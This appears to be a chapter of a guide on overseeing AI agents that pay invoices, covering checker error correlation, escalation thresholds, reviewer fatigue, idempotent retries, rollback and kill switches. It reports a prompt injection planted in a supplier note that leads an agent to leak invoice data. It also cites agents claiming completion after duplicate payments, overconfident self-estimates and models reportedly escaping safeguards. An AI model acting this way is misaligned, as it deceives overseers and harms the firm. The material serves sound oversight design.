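A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Most of the evidence comes from outside finance. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses, and measured how often they were wrong on the same items. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

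n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

separate judges. Ten judges, made by running five small models with two different prompts each, had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56. The three together were therefore worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

This matters even more when one model checks another. Suppose the agent gets 80 of the firm's 10,000 invoices wrong, a share of p = 0.008, and a second model doing the same work has the same error rate. The chance that both are wrong on the same invoice is

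p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the agent's errors and the second model's errors are independent (ρ = 0), both are wrong on fewer than one invoice a month. If ρ = 0.56, both are wrong on about 45 a month, so the second model misses more than half of the agent's mistakes. The correlation for invoices could be quite different, but the firm can measure it by running both models on past invoices with known errors.

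Choosing a checking model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, who tested newer models, found almost the same correlation between errors across companies as within one. Even a different type of checker can repeat the errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of grading model and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other model's confident mistakes.

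Li found no evidence that hiding the agent's explanation from the judge helps. In a randomised test, judges who saw the agent's closing message were no more likely to accept failed code. Giving the checker evidence that the agent did not use is probably more useful. For example, if the agent relied on the wrong receipt, a second model that reads the same receipt may accept it, but code that looks up the order in the warehouse system will not.

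The agent's own review is the weakest check because the agent may repeat the reasoning that caused the mistake. Guan and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often fail to correct themselves without outside information. A review can still catch an empty field or an unsent message with little effort. It is more useful if the harness makes the agent look up the order again, because the agent then compares its work with the source.

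### How many flags are real

When faults are rare, most flags can be false alarms, as with planted instructions. Suppose 80 of the firm's 10,000 monthly invoices are faulty, and a checker flags 90% of the faulty ones and 2% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty invoices | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Sound invoices | 198 | 9,722 | 9,920 |
| Total | 270 | 9,730 | 10,000 |

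Only 72 of the 270 flags, about 27%, mark faulty invoices, because there are 124 times as many sound invoices as faulty ones. The checker is still worth having. At five minutes per flag, a clerk would need 22.5 hours a month to find the 72 faulty invoices. In the same time, the clerk could check 270 random invoices and would find about two faulty ones.

FormaFin's results show the same effect. When it checked Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was right 97.0% of the time, about 72 of roughly 212 flags marked real errors. When it checked Mistral-7B, which was right only 24.1% of the time, about 98% of the flags did. It caught errors and wrongly flagged correct answers at similar rates in both cases, and the main difference was how many errors each model made.

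With a better agent, a smaller share of the flags are therefore real. If the number of faulty invoices falls from 80 to 8, the checker still raises about 207 flags, of which only seven are real. To raise that share, the firm has to reduce false flags. With 80 faulty invoices, cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.5% reduces the total to about 122 flags, of which 59% are real. Comparing order numbers in code may lower the false-flag rate more easily than changing a second model's instructions.

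The eight missed invoices are worth about €16,000. If a second checker also caught 90% of errors, and its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, it would miss fewer than one of the eight on average. If it missed the same invoices as the first, all eight would still go through.

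## Deciding when a person must approve

The checker in the last calculation flagged 270 of the invented firm's 10,000 monthly invoices. A clerk has to review these, but a flag is only one reason to involve a person. An agent escalates when it hands a decision to a person instead of acting. Too little escalation lets costly errors through, and too much gives the clerk more cases than anyone can read carefully.

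### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth its cost when

chance of error × loss if wrong > cost of review.

Suppose a review costs the firm €5. Five minutes of a clerk's time at €40 an hour accounts for €3.33 of this, a day's delay on a €2,000 invoice for €0.44, and overheads for the rest. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the chance of error above which the firm should ask:

| Payment | Loss if wrong | Ask a person above |
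|---|---|---|
| €2,000, half recoverable | €1,000 | 5 / 1,000 = 0.5% |
| €10,000, irreversible | €10,000 | 5 / 10,000 = 0.05% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this cut-off gives the lowest expected cost, provided the estimated chance of error is accurate. They state the cut-off as a minimum confidence, which here would be 99.5% and 99.95%.

Without the checker, a clerk should review every €2,000 invoice, because 80 of the firm's 10,000 invoices are faulty, or 0.8%, which is above the 0.5% threshold. That would cost €50,000 a month and prevent up to €80,000 of losses. With the checker, a clerk should review all 270 flagged invoices, because 27% of them are faulty. This would cost €1,350. Only eight of the other 9,730 invoices are faulty, or 0.08%, so the firm can pay an ordinary €2,000 invoice in this group without a clerk's approval.

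At a 0.08% chance of error, a €5 review is worth paying for once the possible loss exceeds about €6,100, so an irreversible payment of €10,000 should go to a person even if it hasn't been flagged.

These calculations assume that the clerk finds every error. If the clerk finds only half, a review prevents half as much loss and every cut-off doubles. The cut-off for the €2,000 payment rises to 1%, and the €6,100 figure rises to about €12,200. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reviewer's reliability in its escalation formula for the same reason.

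### Why the agent's own confidence is a poor guide

One way to estimate the chance of error on a particular invoice is to ask the agent how sure it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. One agent wrote the code, and a second agent built on the same model read it and estimated the chance that it worked.

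| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely distinguished successful tasks from failed ones. Given one of each, GPT-5.2 Codex rated the successful task higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success when it had seen only the task and the existing code, citing doubt that an agent could find the right setting. After it read a plausible solution, its estimate rose to 82%, but the solution failed.

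An agent's confidence partway through a run does not help much in deciding whether a person must approve. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that on long tasks, confidence averaged 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

Models can overestimate or underestimate their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, including whether a lender approved a loan. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates were almost right on average, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on comment moderation.

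Models also differ in how readily they ask for help. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models an accuracy figure for each case, GPT-5-mini tended to ask only when that figure fell to about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to ask when it was below about 91%. A firm that writes "ask if you are unsure" in the prompt could therefore see the number of escalations change sharply when it switches models.

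Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as a question, GPT-5-mini chose the lower-cost option 64.7% of the time by default and 87.1% of the time when the prompt stated the costs and the model had more time to reason. The choice takes one multiplication and one comparison, so the firm should use code to make it.

### Calibrating confidence against outcomes

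Confidence is calibrated if, of all the invoices the agent rates at 99%, about 99% are right. A firm can get there without changing the model. It records the agent's stated confidence on past invoices, has a clerk establish which were faulty, and uses the observed error rate instead of the stated one. Suppose a full audit of one month gives these figures:

| Agent's stated confidence | Invoices | Faulty | Observed error rate |
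|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 7,000 | 21 | 0.3% |
| 95% to 99% | 2,500 | 25 | 1.0% |
| Below 95% | 500 | 34 | 6.8% |

With a cut-off of 0.5%, the firm would pay the invoices in the top group and send the other 3,000 to a clerk. Checking those would take 250 hours, and they would include 59 of the 80 faulty invoices. The checker found 72 of the 80 with 270 flags, because it used evidence the agent did not have.

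Calibration corrects the size of the estimates but cannot add information to them. When Kaddour and colleagues calibrated GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates, the average gap between estimate and outcome fell from 42 percentage points to one, but the estimates were no better for distinguishing successes from failures. If all three groups in the table had an error rate of 0.8%, the firm would know its overall error rate precisely but still not know which invoices to review.

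The model can also learn from outcomes how confident to be. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the final result of simulated household tasks. The average gap between confidence and result fell from 42 points to below 12. The agent mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to predict which attempts at the same task would fail. An invoice agent trained this way might learn that bad scans are hard without noticing that it has just misread one. A gap of several points is also far too large for a cut-off of 0.5%.

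Low cut-offs need a lot of evidence. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a standard statistical result: to claim with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some threshold, one needs about 3 / threshold audited cases without a single error. For the firm's two payments that means

3 / 0.005 = 600 invoices and 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 invoices,

or 50 and 500 hours of checking. The audit has to be a random sample of paid invoices, since a supplier who was overpaid may never complain. The firm should also repeat it for each new model and each kind of task. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that the calibration of agents depends on the type of tool they use.

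### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

An agent deceived by a forged letter may be very sure of itself. Some events should therefore send a payment to a person whatever the agent's confidence:

| Trigger | Why confidence does not settle it | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| New payee | The firm has no earlier payments to compare | Confirms who ordered from this supplier |
| Changed bank details | A fraudulent notice can look genuine | Phones the supplier on a known number |
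| Conflicting records | At least one record is wrong | Asks the warehouse or the buyer |
| Amount above a threshold | Even a rare error is expensive | Compares the invoice with the contract |
| Failed check | Separate evidence contradicts the agent | Examines the comparison that failed |

Code has to detect all five, for the same reason it has to determine which invoices have a purchase order. The Financial Stability Board also tells firms in its final guidance to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, CNA reported.

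A textbook rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) escalates an action if confidence is low, the cost is over budget or the action is irreversible. The last condition is too broad for a payments department. Every settled payment is irreversible, so the rule would send all 10,000 invoices to a clerk. Irreversibility works better as an input to the loss calculation, where it lowers the cut-off for large payments and leaves it unchanged for small ones.

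Repeated blocked actions can also trigger human approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent running under Auto Mode, the company's automatic command reviewer, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### What the reviewer must see

A clerk who sees only "Pay €2,000 to this supplier?" cannot tell whether the payment is wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the content of the approval screen matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved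 and the file name is harmless, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the full rows.

The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each volunteer decided on six harmless and six forbidden requests.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
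| + exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| + original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more evidence. The last change, linking the relevant log entries and stating their combined effect, may have helped further, but the difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers let through 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each of the fuller screens.

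For the paper invoice from the start, where 38 of 40 boxes arrived and an agent wrongly proposes to pay in full, the clerk's screen could contain four things:

| Element | What the clerk reads |
|---|---|
| Source documents | The invoice for 40 boxes, next to the warehouse receipt for 38 |
| Proposed action | Pay €2,000 today to the account on file |
| Failed check | Quantity billed exceeds quantity received by 2 |
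| Consequence | The firm pays €100 too much and can only ask for it back |

The firm should draw these from its own records and the actual payment request, not from the agent's summary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, and the last row follows that proposal.

The failed check belongs near the top, because people respond to visible faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its tests, and sometimes passed them despite being faulty. Participants readily noticed the failed tests. They often missed the faults that passed the tests while remaining highly confident, and many ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault. A clerk will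 likewise be most likely to miss errors in invoices that no checker has flagged.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion too readily and to discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

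Reviewers let errors through partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. If a clerk can approve an invoice with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the firm is encouraging the clerk to approve invoices that should be rejected.

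*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on work that fitted their jobs, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Accounts clerks are more like the experts, but so were the radiologists, who still showed the bias.

### Routine approval

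Approving an agent's actions all day is a different task from judging one mammogram, and people do it less well. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

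Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped six that it had missed, so having a person repeat the automatic check would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic ran this study to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, so real developers may be more careful. But Anthropic's usage data fit the same pattern. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most prompts probably concerned harmless commands, which explains part of the gap. The rest may be because a plan gives people more to think about than a permission prompt does.

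A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors changes the calculation at the start of this section. The cut-off for the €2,000 payment rises from 0.5% to

0.5% / 0.136 ≈ 3.7%.

The flagged invoices would still justify a review at that rate, since 27% of them are faulty.

People without a technical background do better than those testers but still approve many excessive actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. Those who had to approve or reject each action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

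Another group of participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. The comparison is imperfect because Yan did not assign all participants at random and because "never" rules blocked some actions before they reached the person. Still, choosing "ask" only postponed the decision until the agent requested approval, when people tended to agree. If a firm already knows it would refuse an action, such as an agent changing a supplier's bank details, it should set the rule to "never".

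### How much a clerk can review

At five minutes each, reviewing everything is a different job from reviewing the flags:

| | All invoices | Flagged invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a month | 10,000 | 270 |
| Hours a month | 833 | 22.5 |
| Reviews a day | 500 | 13 or 14 |

The 833 hours are just over five full-time jobs. Five clerks working eight-hour days can review 480 invoices a day, so the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 400 by the end of the month. For this reason, *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models human review as a queue, with one cost for each review and another for the time cases spend waiting.

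The clerks would probably speed up instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about coding agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do.

Sending more actions to a reviewer can then let more dangerous ones through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and less reliable with each one after that. When the software escalated all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated only 64% of the test actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it only shows what could happen, but Anthropic's testers also got worse as the prompts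 accumulated.

Companies that sell agents have drawn a similar conclusion. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

Even with few cases to review, the reviewer's accuracy matters as much as the checker's. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-benefit payments. It assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. The result was the same whichever figure was lowered to 60%, with 17 jurisdictions able to reach their error target through flagged cases alone. If the firm's clerk corrects 80% of the 72 faulty invoices among the flags, about 58 get fixed. The other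 14 remain uncorrected, as do the eight that the checker missed.

### Safeguard or blame

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is a critical safeguard. Agents choose their own steps, so nobody can list every failure in advance, and testing them thoroughly costs more than most firms can afford. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs. Human review has an advantage in payments because a clerk can phone the warehouse and learn something that isn't in any record.

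The opposing view is that the approver mostly absorbs the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears responsibility for a system's failure despite having little control over it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites her work together with Ben Green's criticism of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. An invoice department can easily create this situation by requiring one clerk to approve 500 invoices in an eight-hour day. The clerk has about 58 seconds for each invoice, but the log will list the clerk as the approver of every wrong payment.

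The two views disagree about whether the person can find errors, which depends on how the firm arranges the work. The evidence is against approval as the main safeguard for routine actions. Approval seems to work better when people get few cases, see the evidence and have a real choice, although even the best screen in the volunteers' study let through almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. The firm should therefore rely on hard limits and checkers for ordinary invoices and send the clerk only the cases they cannot settle.

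The firm can also measure how well the clerk catches errors. Each month, someone other than the clerk could add 20 invoices with known errors to the queue and block their payment in the bank software. If the clerk stops 18 of them, approval is protecting the firm's money. If only three are stopped, the firm should shorten the queue or improve the approval screen before it holds the clerk responsible for the next wrong payment.

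## Recovering from failed steps and shutting an agent down

A clerk can stop a payment only before it is sent. Suppose the invented firm's agent submits the €1,900 payment for the 38 boxes of paper and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The agent cannot tell from the timeout whether the bank never received the request, made the payment but its reply was lost, or is still processing the request.

If the agent gives up, the supplier may go unpaid, and if it sends the request again, the firm may pay twice. Suppose 0.5% of the firm's 10,000 monthly requests time out after the bank has paid, and the agent resends each one. The firm then makes 50 duplicate payments a month, which cost

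50 × €2,000 = €100,000.

A rule that allows one payment per invoice number prevents duplicate payments from retries only if it counts requests that got no reply. But the rule then also blocks a retry when the first request never arrived.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The bank stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored result instead of paying a second time. For the paper invoice, it works like this:

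1. The harness creates a key, such as "invoice 4711, payment 1", and saves it before sending anything.
2. It sends the €1,900 request with the key and gets no reply.
3. It sends the identical request again with the same key.
4. If the bank has not paid yet, it pays now. If it has, it returns the original confirmation.

Each payment needs its own key, even when several payments are for the same invoice. If the two missing boxes arrive next week, the firm will owe another €100, and a request that reuses the old key would not pay it.

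To measure how much keys help, Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as billing customers and sending emails, while software injected faults. The table shows how often four of the models duplicated an action, first when only a few services accepted keys and then when all of them did:

| What happened to the first request | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
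|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service was still processing it | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

When agents could attach a key, they did so in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates came mostly from agents that left the key out of their first attempt. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of requests still in progress, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, and both duplicated the action. The harness should therefore create the key and prevent the model from changing it.

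### Checking the status before a retry

If a bank does not accept keys, the agent can look up the payment before trying again. This works well if the bank has already finished processing it. In Li's study, the six strongest models almost always checked first, and duplicated only 0.5% of actions when the reply was lost.

But the same models duplicated 56% of actions when the first request was still in progress. Suppose the agent sends a payment at 10:00:00 and stops waiting at 10:00:30. At 10:00:40 it checks the account, finds no payment and sends another. The bank completes the first request at 10:01:30, so the firm pays twice.

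More careful checking cannot solve this. If the first request was lost, the agent can complete the payment only by sending it again at some point, say after ten minutes. If the request was instead delayed by eleven minutes, the agent has the same evidence at ten minutes, so it sends a duplicate payment. Li proves that any method based only on checking has this problem unless the agent has an upper bound on the delay.

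Waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs when every request took 90 seconds, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait gave the right result in 84%. With keys, agents got the right result in 92% of runs and took less than a minute on average.

An invoice can wait much longer than an hour. If the bank rejects or settles every request by the next morning, the firm can hold its 50 uncertain payments until then. Holding them costs €0.44 each, or about €22 a month instead of €100,000.

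Agents were less likely to duplicate an action when they had no way to check it (13% of runs) than when they could look it up (28% to 31%). Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated operator, who knew what had happened. If a payment's status is still unclear the next day, the firm should likewise refer it to a clerk.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

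### Retry limits and circuit breakers

Resending a payment will not help if the bank has rejected the account number. If the bank is overloaded, the harness could retry after one, two and four minutes, then hold the payment if those attempts fail.

Many software libraries retry requests automatically, without showing the retries to the model. When Li added up to three such retries, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The firm should switch off automatic retries for payments without a key.

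A retry limit applies to one payment. A circuit breaker is code that stops all payments when failures suggest a wider problem. Suppose it trips after three timeouts in a row. If 0.5% of requests normally time out independently, the chance that three particular requests all do is

0.005³ = 0.000000125,

or about one false alarm in 67 years at 10,000 payments a month. Three timeouts in a row therefore almost certainly mean that something is wrong with the bank or the connection. After half an hour, the harness can send one harmless status request and resume payments if the bank answers.

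The firm can detect a faulty agent the same way. For example, a breaker could trip when the day's payments outnumber the day's approved invoices, or when a checker flags ten invoices in a row.

### Undoing several steps

An agent may also fail halfway through a task. A common way to clean up is the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. It divides a long transaction into small steps, each with a compensating action that reverses its effect. If a step fails, software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

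| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve €1,900 on the purchase order | Release the reservation | Nothing |
| Record the invoice as owed | Add a reversing entry | Both entries in the ledger |
| Schedule the payment for Friday | Cancel it before Friday | A cancelled instruction |
| The bank settles the payment | None | The supplier has the money |

If the bank refuses the schedule in the third step, the harness reverses the ledger entry and then releases the reservation. Once the payment has settled, the firm can only ask for the money back. A blockchain transfer has the same problem, because only the recipient can send the tokens back. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore calls compensation weaker than prevention for irreversible payments.

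*Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always restore to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only partly. Restoring only the context can lead the agent to repeat an action. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to a point before a completed transfer. It repeated the transfer in all ten trials because it generated a new reference that the simulated bank did not recognise.

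A compensating action can also be a mistake. If the agent wrongly concludes that it paid a supplier twice and the supplier returns €1,900, the supplier ends up unpaid. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. The invented firm could let the agent release reservations on its own but require a clerk to approve any refund request.

### Irreversible steps last

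Because the firm cannot undo a settled payment, it should complete everything that might stop the payment first. Suppose the checks together stop 2% of invoices. If the firm pays before running them, then each month it pays

10,000 × 0.02 × €2,000 = €400,000

on invoices that it should have stopped. If it runs the checks first, it pays none of this. The only cost is the delay, which is seconds for code and €0.44 for a day's wait.

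The rule also holds for longer workflows. If a step that might fail comes directly after an irreversible step and does not need its result, the firm can swap the two so that any failure happens before the irreversible action. Repeating such swaps moves the irreversible steps as late as possible.

Steps that have to come after the payment, such as marking the invoice as paid, should be ones that the harness can safely repeat until they succeed.

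A workflow with two irreversible steps has no completely safe order, because the second step can fail after the first has succeeded. Suppose a shipment requires €500 for a customs agent and €2,000 for a carrier, each payment has a 1% chance of failing, and neither is useful without the other. The expected loss is about €20 (1% of €2,000) if the firm pays the carrier first and about €5 if it pays the customs agent first. If both payments are equally likely to fail, the firm should make the smaller one first.

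### Experiments with rollback

Methods for undoing agents' actions are still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that applies the ordering rule automatically. The software carries out reversible actions immediately and undoes them if a later step fails. It holds irreversible actions, such as transfers and emails, until the rest of the task has succeeded.

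In a test on 30 simulated retail tasks, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes. Most other methods, including ordinary sagas, managed 0% to 7%. But a simpler method that restored a saved state and replayed the steps reached 53%, one task fewer than Atomix.

Atomix's advantage was clearer with irreversible actions. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that the agent should not have sent and released all 500 valid ones. This protection depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. If they labelled the payment tool as reversible, Atomix would send payments immediately.

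Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, used ordinary code to record every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions. The researchers compared it with *SagaLLM* (2025), which has a language model plan the steps and their compensating actions in advance. They tested both on tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention:

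| Task | Plain agent | Agent told to undo failures | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights, where the third always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

To succeed at the last task, a method had to cancel the first two bookings. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four methods failed in all three runs. These results show that rollback can fail, but three runs are too few to show how often. Perera and colleagues also had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original might have done better or worse.

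Rollback can also run out of control. When SagaLLM ran one task without its limits, it replanned ten times and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. A firm should therefore limit compensating actions as well as payments.

If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool changes nothing. This assumption is dangerous for settled payments, which have no compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring explicit authorisation for every action that software cannot compensate for, which is safer.

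### Levels of fallback

If retries and rollback do not solve the problem, the firm needs a way to keep working with less help from the agent, or none. It could prepare five levels:

| Level | Example of a trigger | What keeps running | Open payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | One request times out | Everything | The harness resends the request with the same key |
| 2. Simpler fixed procedure | The model's provider is down | A script pays invoices that exactly match their order and receipt | The script resolves unanswered requests before it takes new invoices |
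| 3. Read-only operation | The bank statement shows a payment without an invoice | The agent matches invoices but cannot pay | The firm holds scheduled payments |
| 4. Human queue | The agent's matches are also unreliable | Clerks process invoices, earliest due date first | A clerk asks the bank about each unanswered request |
| 5. Full stop | A payment goes to an account not on file | Nothing that can make payments | The firm cancels every payment that has not settled |

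The firm does not have to go through the levels in order. A payment to an unknown account should trigger a full stop immediately. Clerks should stop making payments too, because the fault may be in software they share with the agent.

The fixed procedure makes a long outage much easier to manage. A clerk who takes five minutes per invoice can process 96 in an eight-hour day. Without the agent, 404 of the day's 500 invoices would be left over, or 2,020 after five days. If a script could pay 70% of the invoices, only 54 a day would be left over, or 270 after five days.

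For a full stop, the firm should not rely on telling the agent to stop. It could proceed like this:

1. Revoke the agent's payment credential at the bank connection.
2. Stop every copy of the agent and any programs it has started.
3. Cancel scheduled payments that have not settled.
4. Ask the bank for the status of every request without a reply, using a separate read-only login.
5. Save the logs before anyone repairs or restarts the agent.

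Revoking the credential comes first because it prevents further losses while the firm deals with the rest. It does not recall requests the bank has already received, so the third and fourth steps are also necessary.

Any clerk should be able to stop the agent, but two managers should have to agree to restart it. Stopping all payments for a day delays 500 invoices and costs about €220, while the firm's spending cap still allows losses of up to €1.2 million. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of losing the full €1.2 million that day is more than about 1 in 5,500.

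### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, the broker that lost more than $460 million in 2012, had no procedure for stopping its faulty software, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so orders with this setting started the old code on the missed server.

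The old program was supposed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had filled the total. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares and had not retested the old program. The program therefore could not detect when it had filled the customer's order, and it kept sending smaller ones.

On 1 August, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short (sold without owning them).

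Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

- **Warnings before trading began.** From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails naming the old program. Staff did not normally review these messages, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
- **A limit that stopped nothing.** The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it.
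- **Monitoring without alarms.** Senior staff saw the positions growing. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and its reports became inaccurate when trading was heavy.
- **A repair that made things worse.** Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old program on those servers too.

The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the software ran. If the loss grew evenly, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They tried to diagnose the problem while orders kept going out.

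A circuit breaker could have stopped the orders without waiting for a diagnosis. The SEC gives the example of a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the router. It paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

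Knight's software followed fixed rules and contained no language model. An agent may be harder to diagnose because it can choose different actions in similar situations, so stopping it before looking for the cause is even more important.

### What US banks were doing in November 2026

US banks began tightening controls on their own agents after OpenAI's experimental models broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The article relies on unnamed banking and industry sources and does not identify which banks use which controls. The full text in the Hindustan Times shows how many sources supported each claim:

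| Reported control | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems, and better detection of harmful activity | Four |
| Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent and identify processes it created | Four |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

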